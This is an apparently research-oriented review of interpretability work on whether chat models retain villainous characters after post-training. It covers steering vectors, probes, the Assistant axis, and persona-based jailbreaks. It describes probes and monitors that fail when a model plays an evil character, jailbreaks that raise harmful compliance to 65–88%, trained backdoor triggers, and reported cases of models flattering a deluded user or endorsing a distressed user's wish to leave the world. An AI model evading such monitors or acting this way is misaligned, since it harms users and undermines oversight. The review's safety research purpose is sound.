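A model can read a user's account of a cruel boss, write the boss's lines in a story, or answer the user cruelly in its own turn. No experiment seems to have followed a single villain direction through all three cases. The closest experiments each compare two of the cases, but they study something other than a villain.

Sofroniew and colleagues had a model write dialogues in which the human's and the Assistant's emotions were chosen independently. They then computed separate vectors for each party's emotion during that party's own turns and during the other's. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the vector for the current speaker's emotion was nearly the same whether the human or the Assistant was speaking, and it was nearly perpendicular to the vector for the other party's emotion. The pattern held when generic names replaced "Human" and "Assistant",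 so the model appears to distinguish the current speaker from the other party without using a special set of emotion directions for the Assistant. Vectors from third-person stories were closer to those for the current speaker than to those for the other party.

If cruelty works like this, the same direction would be active while the model reads a cruel user's message and while it writes a cruel reply. That would help explain why vectors taken from descriptions of Alex could steer the Assistant. It would also be crucial where the reading is taken. In Sofroniew and colleagues' tests, emotion readings at the colon just before the Assistant's reply correlated with the emotions in the reply at 0.87, compared with 0.59 for readings at the end of the user's message. We could therefore predict little about the model's next turn from a villain reading on the user's words. But a villain's values may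 work differently from emotions, since they are supposed to last and emotions can change from one sentence to the next.

*Slot Machines* (2026) similarly reports that when the user or the Assistant described itself, the models represented its traits in essentially the same way as a third party's. But the experiment covered only descriptions, such as "I am ruthless", and not behavior, such as being ruthless toward the user.

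Playing a character seems to differ from depicting one. *Many Are My Names* (2026) used sparse autoencoders to study the Assistant and four personas that a model played at a user's request. Some latents associated with the Assistant's nature and traits affected the role-played personas but not the characters in stories the model wrote. The model apparently keeps part of the Assistant active when it plays a role, which may be why an Assistant playing Voldemort can still refuse a harmful request. These results suggest that researchers should read a villain direction alongside the Assistant's latents. If the villain reading is high and the Assistant's latents are also active, the model could be performing. A high reading without them, in the model's own turn, would be more worrying. Nobody appears to have tried using both measurements on a discouraged character.

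Even a high reading just before the model's turn can be misleading. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a repost of a 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, found that harmless questions about the model itself activated features related to familiar ideas about AI. It warns that an active feature for AI endangering humans does not imply that the model has malicious goals. For example, a model may need the idea of a dangerous AI to explain that it is not dangerous.

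### Why a probe built on the Assistant may misread other characters

Researchers usually build persona vectors and safety probes from a model's behavior as the Assistant, but hope to use them to detect when it acts as something else. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, compares vectors extracted from the default Assistant with vectors extracted while the model is prompted to play other characters. The vector for a trait such as assertiveness changed with the character, and the changes were consistent across traits and characters. They were also accompanied by differences in how well steering and probes worked. A monitor built from the Assistant's behavior may therefore become less reliable as the model moves away from the Assistant, which is when a developer would need it most.

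Fine-tuning can have a similar effect. In the Llama model that Sturgeon and colleagues studied, the truth direction after emergent misalignment had a cosine similarity of only about 0.58 with the original direction, so they trained a new probe for each fine-tuned model.

Gilg and colleagues trained a probe on Gemma's preferences as the Assistant, then used it to score conversations in which the model carried out harmful or harmless tasks. Harmful tasks scored 4.52 lower than harmless ones when the model was the Assistant, but 1.15 higher when a prompt made it play an evil character. A similar probe built on a separate text-embedding model still scored harmful tasks lower, so the wording of the conversations does not easily explain the reversal. The original probe's direction seems to represent what the current character favors. A monitor that treated low scores as a sign of harm would work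 for the Assistant but fail when the model played the evil character.

Steering along this direction gave a matching result. It made the evil character more evil but did not make the Assistant measurably evil. The direction therefore affects what a villain says, but it is not a villain direction. Testing only the Assistant would have missed this effect.

The probe transferred only partly. Its predictions correlated weakly with the evil character's preferences, at 0.24, although the Assistant's preferences correlated with the evil character's at −0.15. Transfer between the Assistant and a version of Qwen-3.5-122B fine-tuned to be a sadist was essentially zero in both directions. This second case used a different model, and fine-tuning instead of a prompt, so it is unclear which change caused the weaker transfer.

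Once the model has started to play a character other than the Assistant, a low reading from an "evil" probe built from Assistant text is therefore weak evidence that a villain is absent. The obvious remedy is to rebuild the probe from text the model writes as the villain, but this may be impossible for the most strongly discouraged characters because the model may refuse to write that text, as gpt-oss-20b did.

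## Does steering reveal a character the model kept, or produce the behavior itself?

Steering avoids one weakness of probes because it shows an effect on what the model writes. The argument that successful steering proves a character survived post-training rests on the simplicity of the steering vector. The vector is a single list of a few thousand numbers, which the experimenter adds at every token, whatever the user asked. It cannot contain a villain's views on lost wallets, careers and dinner guests. If the steered model gives relevant and malicious answers on all three, its later layers must have computed them. The experimenter did not change those layers, so on this argument they must already have been able to produce the villain's answers.

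This is a strong argument about machinery, and it fits the transfer result in gpt-oss-20b, where the original model's layers turned a borrowed vector into evil text. But the machinery could be either a whole character that post-training made unlikely, or knowledge of villains and a general ability to write, which the vector combines in a way that no text would. Some behavior that seems villainous may also not depend on a villain character.

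### Refusals can fail without a villain

If steering breaks whatever makes a model refuse harmful requests, the model will answer them. The answers may look like a villain's even though the Assistant is still just trying to help. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) steered chat models from several families with random vectors 0.75 to 2 times as long as a typical activation. In the ICLR 2026 version of the paper, this raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to between 1% and 13%. Steering with autoencoder latents for harmless concepts was about as dangerous.

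Vectors for named traits affect refusals more predictably. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six chat models toward traits such as sycophancy and openness, then tried simple jailbreaks. Depending on the trait, steering raised the jailbreaks' success rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. The researchers compared each vector with the model's refusal direction, which is the difference between its mean activations on harmful and harmless requests.

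In the jailbreak setting with the clearest effects, a steering vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variance in the vectors' effects on safety in five of the six models, but only 2% in the smallest model. A trait's meaning did not reliably predict its vector's effect. A vector for opposing LGBTQ rights made models refuse more requests, including harmless ones. A rise in compliance therefore doesn't show that a vector represents a malicious character.

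Li and colleagues also removed each vector's overlap with the refusal direction, using the same subtraction as amnesic probing. In the five larger models, this typically reduced the effect on safety by only 15% to 25%. So although the overlap predicts which vectors do the most damage, most of the damage doesn't depend on it. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal involves several directions, or that later layers restore the part they removed.

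One reply to this objection is that a vector's effect on refusals may be separable from its effect on the trait. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) describes an optimization method that finds the component responsible for the loss of safety, and reports that this component contributes little to the intended effect. Separating the two effects may be harder for an "evil" vector, because its intended effect is itself harmful.

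Steering can also change a model's answers to questions that call for no refusal. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) asked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct how to get ahead quickly in a career. The unsteered model recommended setting goals and building skills. When they added an "evil" persona vector, it advised the user not to waste time on mediocre people and not to hesitate to sabotage. A loss of refusal would not explain this change, because the unsteered model had already answered the question.

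### How far does the push go beyond ordinary text?

A different objection comes from Mishra and colleagues' main result, a proof that, almost surely, no text prompt produces exactly the same activations as steering. A model can accept only finitely many prompts, and each one gives a single point in a continuous space, so a steered activation almost surely matches none of them. They also ran a search that recovers a prompt from its activations, one token at a time. It worked on ordinary activations in three small models but failed at the first token on steered ones.

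The theorem weakens the argument from steering less than it seems to, because it applies to steering of any strength. Adding even a millionth of the steering vector would produce activations that no prompt matches exactly, but nobody would expect the model to behave differently. Mishra and colleagues leave open how close steered activations come to those that prompts produce.

Their tests of behavior are more informative. When they forced answers to harmful requests to begin with the word "Here", Llama-3-8B-Instruct complied 93% of the time, and steering raised compliance to 99%. A version trained to withstand internal disturbances never complied with the "Here" attack, but steering still made it comply 91% of the time. Steering results can therefore greatly overstate how well a particular text attack works. However, these tests measured compliance, and a different prompt might have worked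 on the second model.

An experimenter can judge whether a dose is realistic by running the unedited model on a wide range of text, including villains' lines, and recording the projections onto the steering direction. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the mean projection was 1.4 for ordinary responses and 6.4 for the villain's. Suppose a larger model has the same means, a standard deviation of 1.5 for the villain's projections, and a typical activation length of 40. The table shows the effect of steering on an average ordinary response.

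| Length of push | Share of a typical activation's length | New projection | Distance from the villain's mean, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.06 | 3.9 | −1.7 |
| 5 | 0.125 | 6.4 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 11.4 | +3.3 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 21.4 | +10 |

A push of 5 units moves the response to where villainous text normally is. A push of 20 units moves it ten standard deviations further, even though the push is only half as long as a typical activation. Moskvoretskii and colleagues scaled doses by activation length, which makes them easier to compare between models but doesn't show when a push has moved the response too far. The random pushes in *The Rogue Scalpel* would be 30 to 80 units long on this scale.

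Even when the projection is normal, the activation as a whole may be unlike anything that text produces. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) took a model that expected numbers around 300, with a standard deviation of 100, and steered it in a straight line toward the state for numbers around 700. Halfway there, its predictions centered on 500 but were spread much too widely. The states for different means lie on a curve, and steering along the curve kept the spread about right. Steering halfway from the Assistant to a villain might likewise produce an odd mixture of the two instead of a mildly unpleasant person.

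Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) give the best reply to the dose objection in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*. They found that a model's layers tend to draw disturbed activations back toward regions that natural text occupies, which they call basins. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, activations from refusals and from compliant answers fell into separate basins. When they pushed just the first token of an answer into the refusal basin, the model refused a harmless request, and the activations of the following tokens fell into that basin without further pushing.

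They also steered a Llama model from English to Chinese. On general web text, a tuned fixed dose made the most probable next token Chinese 75% of the time. Adjusting the dose so that each activation landed in the Chinese basin raised this to 78%, so steering worked slightly better when it ended in a natural region. If "evil" steering also moves activations into a basin that villainous text occupies, the objection is much weaker. But these experiments tested refusal and language, not characters. Error correction also makes coherent output weaker evidence that a dose was realistic, because later layers may have corrected an activation that was far from natural.

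### Different vectors can have the same effect

Even at a realistic dose, a successful vector may not be the one the model itself uses. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, start from the fact that a small push changes the scores of possible next tokens by approximately

Δo ≈ c·Jv

where the matrix J describes how strongly each score responds to each entry of the activation. If Jn = 0 for some vector n, the output doesn't respond to n, and J(v + n) = Jv. An experimenter could add any amount of n to the steering vector and see the same output.

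For example, suppose an activation has two entries and a villain's score is their sum. Adding the vector (3, 4) raises the score by 7. Adding any multiple of n = (1, −1) leaves the score unchanged, so (3, 4) + 7n = (10, −3) and (3, 4) − 6n = (−3, 10) also raise it by 7. These last two vectors point more than 90° apart, with a cosine similarity of −0.55, but steering with either has the same effect on the score.

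Similarly, two methods for finding a sentiment vector in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave vectors with a cosine similarity of −0.54, yet the sentiment scores of the steered texts differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. Venkatesh and Kurapath also added random perpendicular vectors to the steering vectors for five traits in two models. This changed the trait scores by an average of 0.12 standard deviations in one model and 0.13 in the other.

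Adding those perpendicular vectors still changed the output, however. For formality in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, adding one changed the next-token scores by 40.9 units, nearly as much as the 43.7 units from steering itself. The experiment therefore shows that different vectors can produce similar trait scores, but not that they produce the same output. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that the output is insensitive to 94% of the dimensions in Llama, but they counted dimensions along which activations hardly varied over 200 prompts. Changing the activations along those dimensions might still affect the output strongly. They acknowledge that they did not verify that low variation implies insensitivity.

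The weaker claim is enough to show that steering alone cannot identify the model's own representation of a villain. The three "evil" vectors that Moskvoretskii and colleagues built, which have cosines below 0.5 with one another, illustrate the same problem. But the argument from steering requires only that some machinery in the model responds to the vector, not that the vector is unique. Natural activations can also help choose between the candidates. If villainous text moves activations along (3, 4) and never along (10, −3), the first vector is the better guide to what the model does without steering.

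### A caricature can score as a character

Most of these experiments use another language model to score the answers. A steered model that boasts about power in every reply could get a very high "evil" score without having stable aims or beliefs. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviors and compared the results with telling the model to adopt each one. They warn that their judge model may have favored exaggerated answers over subtle, realistic ones.

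| Kind of behavior | Steering score | Prompting score |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can shift a disposition but cannot supply the knowledge that a particular identity requires. On this view, an "evil" vector makes answers more malicious without necessarily producing a villain who has goals and a history. Such answers would still matter for safety, but they would be weaker evidence that a whole character survived.

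The ranking of behaviors is not very reliable, though. Across steering strengths, archetypes and formatting styles reached the highest peak scores, while personality and misalignment traits peaked lower. Steering also damaged the answers. Average coherence was 49.3, compared with about 88 for prompting, and relevance to the question fell to 44.0. Hallucination was one of the biggest apparent successes, scoring over 60 points higher than with prompting, but this score may partly reflect damage, since a badly disrupted model might make things up anyway.

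The same model could play public figures when asked, so their low scores aren't evidence that those characters are missing. Steering can also fail because the direction was poorly chosen. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) found that autoencoder latents steered much better than an earlier benchmark suggested when they used labeled text to help choose and label the latents. A discouraged character may therefore still be in the model even if its vector does nothing.

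### Why a random push rarely makes a villain

The main reply to all these objections is that random disturbances are unlikely to produce coherent malice across unrelated questions. In a space of about 4,000 dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the villain's. In the example above, the villain projections of ordinary and villainous text differ by 5. A random push of 20 would typically change the projection by about 0.3, and a push of 80 by about 1.3. The random vectors in *The Rogue Scalpel* probably weakened refusals without activating a villain's direction much.

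Experiments that measured more than compliance provide good evidence that "evil" vectors act on something more specific than the model's general stability. Random directions barely changed trait scores in the OLMo base model, and randomly chosen latents rarely caused misalignment in the open chat models that Vetter and colleagues tested. But a model that only recognizes villains would also have something specific for a vector to act on.

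Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, compared steering vectors derived from insecure code and from harmless, secure code. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code, averaged the change in its activations over 6,000 coding prompts, and added that average to the original model's activations. On two sets of harmful requests, the steered model gave coherent harmful answers 23% and 35% of the time, compared with 0% without steering. A vector built the same way from secure code gave 0% on both sets, and almost every answer was coherent.

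The two vectors were not matched for length, which weakens this control. The secure-code vector may have had less effect only because it was shorter. It also failed to reproduce the effect of fine-tuning on secure code, which had raised harmful answers to 10% and 15%. Another comparison did match length. It used a vector built from the single direction along which the insecure-code changes varied most, and that vector produced no coherent harmful answers on the first set of requests. Length alone therefore doesn't explain the main effect, unless that vector made the answers incoherent.

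Cao and colleagues also show why one dose is not enough. In a separate test on the first set, with steering at a different group of layers, the rate of coherent harmful answers changed with strength as follows:

| Strength | Coherent harmful answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% |
| 2 | 8.6% |
| 2.5 | 37.4% |
| 3 | 12.8% |
| 5 | 0% |

At the highest strength, only 4 of 313 answers were coherent, so the fall to 0% happened because the model lost coherence, not because it became safe. Someone who tested only strengths 1 and 5 would conclude that the vector had almost no effect.

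The study provides limited evidence about characters because it measured compliance with harmful requests. The steered model may mostly have been an Assistant that no longer refused. In one example, it helped a user plan to harass people online, then reminded the user that the subject was sensitive and called for respect, which a villain would be unlikely to do. Researchers should test Cao and colleagues' vectors on ordinary questions, where a loss of refusals would not so easily explain a malicious answer.

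### Controls that would make a steering result informative

A steering experiment should compare the villain's vector with many control vectors of the same length, added at the same layer and tokens. Random directions are easy to beat because, as the forum post *Rogue Scalpel* points out, real activations are not spread evenly over all directions. A shuffled-label control like the one for OLMo is fairer, if the experimenter rescales each control vector to the length of the villain's vector. With 99 such controls, a villain's vector that did no better than chance would score highest only one time in a hundred.

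The experimenter should also report trait scores and coherence over the full range of steering doses, and compare each dose with the natural spread of projections. An effect that appears at doses within the range of villainous text is much better evidence that the model kept the character than one that appears only ten standard deviations beyond that range.

The test questions should be ones the Assistant would readily answer, so that weaker refusals can't explain any malice in the answers. Steering on the same questions with a vector that only suppresses refusal would show how much malice appears without a villain's vector. If the "evil" scores are nearly as high with the refusal vector, the villain vector's scores are little evidence about characters.

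Testing for a stable character requires longer conversations. Raters who don't know which answers came from steering could look for the same aims and values across topics, including when the user pushes back. They should also rate answers from a model steered toward sarcasm or melodrama. If they give those answers high "evil" scores, they are probably responding to style.

Finally, the experimenter could stop steering after the first few sentences and give the text so far to the unedited model, with no stored activations from the steered run. If the model apologizes or returns to helpful advice, the vector was probably sustaining the villain. If it continues as the villain on new questions, the text is enough to sustain the character, although steering produced the opening.

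## Can text alone bring out the characters that post-training discouraged?

Text alone can make open chat models answer most of the harmful requests they would normally refuse, and some conversations move a model away from the Assistant's usual manner without any instruction to play a role. It is less certain that a discouraged character is speaking in these cases, because most studies scored how harmful the answers were, not which character seemed to be giving them.

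Text results are still more direct evidence of residual support than steering results, because every activation comes from the model's own processing of words that a user could type. This is why only the prompt could separate the two models in the earlier toy calculation. But a prompt can also ask for a villain, and an obedient Assistant will then write the villain's lines.

### A map of 275 roles

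The fullest evidence comes from *The Assistant Axis*, which covers three open chat models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers wrote five instructions for each of 275 roles, including consultant, ghost, angel and demon. Each model answered the same 240 questions under every instruction, giving 1,200 answers per role. A judge model marked whether each answer played the role fully, partly or not at all. If at least ten answers played the role fully, the researchers averaged their activations to get a vector for that role. They made a separate vector from the partial answers if there were at least ten of those.

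These vectors vary mainly along a few directions, called principal components. It took 4 components to capture 70% of the variation in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama. The first component ordered the roles almost identically in all three models. In ordinary chats, though, the role directions account for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations. Most of the rest probably reflects the subject and wording of the answer.

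The Assistant axis is a difference between two averages:

v = mean(h | default Assistant) − mean(vectors of fully played roles)

The axis aligns well with the leading direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model. Because the second average covers every role, the axis measures how far the model is from the Assistant but not which character it has moved toward.

To see how much of this map comes from pretraining, the researchers gave Gemma's base version the chat version's answers to read and repeated the analysis. The first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the chat model, and the base and chat vectors for any given role had a similarity above 0.99. The last figure may overstate the match, because if the vectors still contained the average that all roles share, even vectors for different roles would be very similar.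 The components are better evidence that post-training left the map mostly intact, because the researchers computed them after subtracting that average.

Marks and colleagues call the study direct evidence that post-training selects one region of an existing space of characters, and that context can bring out others. The Gemma comparison supports only the first claim. Both versions read the same finished answers, so the comparison shows that they represent a demon's text in nearly the same way, but not how likely either is to write such text.

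### Harmful answers and distance from the Assistant

*The Assistant Axis* tested jailbreaks with prompts alone, without editing the models' activations. It used 1,100 pairs of a role instruction and a harmful question from an existing dataset that covers 44 kinds of harm. The instructions cast the model as someone likely to comply. This is the same kind of prompt that most activated OpenAI's "toxic persona" latent. Depending on the model, 65.3% to 88.5% of the answers were harmful, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when the models received only the questions. The judge model's grades matched a human's on 91.6% of 200 sampled answers, so grading errors are unlikely to explain the gap.

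These models' refusals clearly depend on context. But a harmful answer could come from a villain character, from the Assistant playing a part, or from the Assistant failing to refuse. The researchers could have investigated this with a judge they used in another test, which sorted answers by whether the speaker seemed to be an AI assistant, a human, some other being or a mystical figure. They used it only on 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as lawyer and debugger, which unsteered models typically played while still calling themselves AI. Applying it to the jailbroken answers would take little work.

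Another experiment put the role and the harmful request in separate turns. It paired the 275 roles with ten harmless questions to make 2,750 opening exchanges, then followed each opening separately with each of 440 harmful questions. The farther the first answer was from the Assistant, the more often the second was harmful. The correlation was 0.39 to 0.52 depending on the model, so distance accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation between openings.

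Openings close to the Assistant on this axis very rarely led to harmful answers, so a high reading is reassuring. A low reading is hard to interpret because the angel and the demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave harmful answers more often. That difference must come mostly from other directions, so a monitor that reads only this axis would give the two similar readings.

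### Holding the model near the Assistant

To test whether position on the axis affects harmful answers, the researchers used a method called activation capping. It leaves activations alone while the model is near the Assistant and pushes them back when their projection falls below a floor τ:

h ← h − v·min(v·h − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis, scaled to length one. With τ = 5, an activation with a projection of 2 has 3v added, which raises its projection to 5, while an activation with a projection of 7 is unchanged. The researchers set the floor τ near the Assistant's average projection and applied it in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

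Capping reduced harmful answers to the persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Anthropic puts the reduction at roughly 50% in its summary of the study. Even the lower figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the best of many combinations of layers and floors.

This is good evidence that a model's position on the axis affects its answers. But a 60% cut from rates between 65.3% and 88.5% would leave rates of 26% to 35%, still far above those for the same questions without a jailbreak. Models therefore still gave many harmful answers when their projections at the capped layers were no lower than the Assistant's usual level. The Assistant itself may have given some of these answers, and others may have come from characters that differ from the Assistant in ways the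 axis doesn't capture.

### Performing a role and ceasing to be the Assistant

One of the study's conversations shows that a model can take on a role without acting on the role's values. A jailbreak cast Qwen as a dealer in inside information, and Qwen at first gave unethical advice freely. After several ordinary requests for explanations, its projection returned to the Assistant's range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the reruns. With capping, Qwen still accepted the part but refused the unethical requests or suggested ethical alternatives, much as the Assistant played Voldemort without adopting his conduct.

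*Many Are My Names* found that a model keeps part of the Assistant active while it plays a role. In Gemma-3-4B, latents for the Assistant's habits, such as offering help or reassurance, were active on average in 82% of default replies and 57% of role-played ones. For characters in stories, they were active at most 2.2% of the time. A latent that makes the model describe itself as artificial was active in 47% to 99% of replies, depending on the role, even though the roles included a janitor and a dog. But all four roles were harmless, and a model playing a demon that gives dangerous advice might keep much less of the Assistant active.

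A model can also speak as a different character while its beliefs stay largely the same. When Sturgeon and colleagues used only an instruction to assign Llama 3.3 70B a historical figure, it identified itself as that figure in every answer they checked, but the truth probe's readings barely changed. Versions fine-tuned to play these figures often stayed in character when they gave up a false belief under challenge. They relied on such beliefs in 34.5% of follow-up questions, whereas the version with emergent misalignment relied on its own false claims 82% of the time. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that role-play selects a character the model already contains, while emergent misalignment partly changes the model's view of the world.

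The probe readings may be unreliable. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) evaluated eight earlier probes for truth, deception and lies. Many failed on false statements made during role-play, and all failed at least one of three tests for misleading cues. The models' withdrawals when challenged don't depend on a probe, so they are stronger evidence that the models were performing.

Whether the Assistant was performing matters for predicting what the model will do when nobody has assigned it a role, though it hardly matters to someone who receives dangerous instructions from a chatbot. The jailbreak rates don't measure whether the villain's values carry over to requests outside the role, which is the standard set earlier. In the two-turn experiment, the role instruction presumably stayed in the conversation, so the Assistant may still have been playing the demon on request.

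### Drift when nobody assigns a role

Conversations without a role instruction avoid much of this difficulty. *The Assistant Axis* had a frontier model play users who wanted help with code, help with writing, emotional support or a discussion about the nature of AI. It ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each subject and repeated the experiment with two other models as the users. The coding and writing conversations stayed in the Assistant's range, but the emotional and philosophical ones moved well away from it in all three chat models and with all three simulated users.

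The model's position on the axis depended mostly on what the user had just written, so the word "drift" can mislead if it suggests a gradual slide. The content of the latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. The inside-information conversation fits this, because ordinary questions brought Qwen back. Earlier turns can still matter, because they influence what the user writes next.

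*Many Are My Names* provides evidence that the speaker's manner changes in emotional conversations, so a low reading there may reflect more than emotional language. One latent in the paper is active when the model writes as a character, and turning it down makes the model sound like the Assistant trying to portray one. The latent was active in 4.3% of default Assistant replies overall, but in up to 23% when users expressed stress and 16% when they expressed anger. In some of these replies, the Assistant became theatrical and added stage directions. Gemma switched into this state immediately, while Llama moved into it over several turns.

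*The Assistant Axis* describes one conversation in which Qwen encouraged a user who believed they had discovered a new kind of mind, and another in which Llama claimed a special bond with a distressed user and later endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind. When the researchers replayed the same user messages with capping, Qwen hedged and Llama suggested seeking support from other people. These are individual cases with simulated users, so they don't show how often this happens. But nobody had told either model to play a part, so they are better evidence of residual support than the jailbreaks. They are evidence of support for a devoted companion who agrees with everything, a character that developers also discourage but that is very different from an "evil" one.

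*The Assistant Axis* concludes that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to the Assistant's region, and its abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, keeps that wording. The phrase fits the models' manner, which a single message can change, and their refusals, most of which failed under a role instruction. It is less well supported as a claim about villains, because no one showed that a villain's values outlasted the role. The models also returned to the Assistant after a few practical questions, which suggests that post-training draws them back. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) describes a similar return in a long-running agent, whose identity reverted after its assigned persona was no longer in the system-level instructions, even though the earlier conversation still contained it.

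### Newer models and other languages

The three chat models were not frontier systems and did not use extended reasoning. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 newer models from ten organizations. They took snapshots of a real coding session with 1,242 user turns and asked each model short personal questions, such as its favorite programming language, at different points. A judge scored the answers from 0 to 3 for how well they kept the Assistant's usual manner. For comparison, the models also answered the questions after meaningless text of the same length.

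In 17 of the 23 models, the coding session lowered the score by at least 0.30 points. A model that normally says it has no preferences might say that it loved Python. This qualifies the earlier finding that coding keeps models in their usual character, although that study measured activations in much shorter conversations. Text from unrelated sessions had a comparable effect, and one short reminder restored the usual manner in nearly every model tested. Results with placebo reminders suggest that much of this recovery came from a general reset rather than the reminder's content.

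Ding and colleagues' results show that ordinary text can still easily shift the default manner of recent models. They do not assume that any inner persona had changed, and a stated preference for Python is not evidence of a villainous character. The results do not establish whether "evil" characters have become harder to reach.

The original study also did not vary language, another kind of context. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, built a separate Assistant axis for Qwen3-32B in each of 31 languages. Cosine similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish down to 0.378 for Swahili. Two independent extractions in Swahili had a cosine similarity of 0.886, so noise explains only part of the difference. On the English axis, the default Assistant was closer to the role-playing end in languages with less text on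 the web. The default Assistant stayed above the English cap only in English, so the published setting would alter ordinary replies in the other 30 languages.

When told to play a role, however, Qwen did so fully in only 38% of answers in the languages with the least web text, compared with 82% in those with the most. A position near the role-playing end therefore does not by itself mean that the model will readily take on another character. Weaker command of a language could explain both the position and the lower rate of role-playing.

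Yoo and colleagues also tested a persona-based jailbreak in nine languages. With the jailbreak text alone and no steering, Qwen gave clear and useful help with 51.1% of the harmful requests. Steering toward the Assistant lowered this to 22.9%, while steering away raised it only to 57.7%. The prompt alone apparently produced most of the effect that steering away from the Assistant could have.

### When the same text fails before fine-tuning and works afterwards

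Persona-based prompts do not always work so well. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) wrote prompts that matched an "evil", sycophantic or hallucinating character without explicitly assigning a role. These prompts succeeded on 0% to 1% of 100 harmful requests with the original Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B chat models, and on 45% to 81% after the models were fine-tuned on answers written in character.

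The original models' low rates are hard to compare with those in *The Assistant Axis*. Su and colleagues used different prompts and counted an attack as successful only if the answer contained usable instructions or code, so a villainous speech alone would have counted as a failure. Zero successes in 100 attempts is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Still, these results suggest that text suited to a character may not be enough to bring it out.

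Su and colleagues argue that fine-tuning teaches a lasting disposition, which they call a character, and that jailbreaks and hidden triggers both activate it. In the fine-tuned Qwen model, successful jailbreaks produced high projections onto an "evil" persona vector, while direct requests that failed did not. But they measured these projections on the answers themselves. Any malicious answer would probably score high on a vector built from malicious text, whatever had caused the answer, and a refusal would score low. Su and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is only correlational. A stronger test would be to subtract the "evil" vector while the model processes a jailbreak that normally works, and check whether the jailbreak then fails.

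Their trigger experiment shows how much a failed search can miss. They trained models on 500 malicious answers to questions that began with a particular word or phrase, and 500 good answers to the same questions without it. Without the trigger, the resulting models refused 92% to 97% of harmful requests. With the trigger and a prompt that matched the character, 44% to 95% of attacks succeeded. They deliberately trained this character into the models, so the experiment is not evidence that ordinary post-training leaves one behind. But these models do have residual support for a discouraged character, and a tester who never tried the trigger would probably have concluded that they had almost none.

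## Can the tendency to act as a character be removed while knowledge of it is kept?

If a model lost the disposition to act as a villain but could still write a convincing one on request, that would be the clearest evidence that support for a character is distinct from knowledge of it. Researchers have stopped a malicious disposition from forming during fine-tuning, but they have not shown that the model could still depict malicious people afterward. The one direct attempt to separate support from knowledge found no separation, though it was a weak test.

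Post-training may make the tendency to act as a discouraged character rare without removing it. Ordinary assistants rarely bully users but can write a bully for a novel. This doesn't prove that the tendency is gone, because role instructions can make many of them answer harmful requests. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), an early study of toxic language, found the same pattern. Further training made a model less likely to produce toxic text unprompted, but prompts could still elicit it.

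### One answer, two descriptions of the speaker

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports the most detailed experiments on this question, using Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The model first answers a question under a neutral system prompt. It then reads its answer twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as reckless and harmful, and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful and helpful. The answer is identical both times, so the difference in activations over its tokens reflects the prompt's description of the speaker.

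Nadaf repeated this with 12 questions in each of four fields (medicine, finance, sports and code) at 24 layers, which gave 288 differences per field. For each field, the four perpendicular directions that best captured these differences define a subspace, the set of all points reachable by combining them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the subspaces for different fields overlapped by 0.513 on average, while two random subspaces of this size would overlap by about 0.0008 (4/5120). The model therefore represents a reckless doctor and a reckless programmer in partly the same way. About 82% of what the fields shared lay outside a similar subspace for writing style.

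Unlike a persona vector, this subspace can be found without having the model write in character, so the method should also work for characters a model refuses to play. But the subspace represents what the model has been told about a speaker, which is closer to knowledge of a character than to a tendency to act as one. Nadaf acknowledges that finding the subspace doesn't show that the model would act on the description.

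### Removing and adding the subspace

Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on reckless financial advice, which normally makes it broadly misaligned. In one version, the experiment removed the subspace from the activations at three middle layers throughout training:

h ← h − (q₁·h)q₁ − (q₂·h)q₂ − (q₃·h)q₃ − (q₄·h)q₄

Here q₁ to q₄ are the four directions, each of length one. This is the operation from amnesic probing, applied to four directions at once and during training. Nadaf then tested the model without removing the subspace, so the results reflect what its parameters had learned.

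A judge model scored answers to questions unrelated to finance. The table gives the share that were coherent and misaligned.

| Experiment | Reckless-speaker subspace | Random control |
|---|---|---|
| Removed during fine-tuning (27.7% without removal) | 0.0% | 27.5% |
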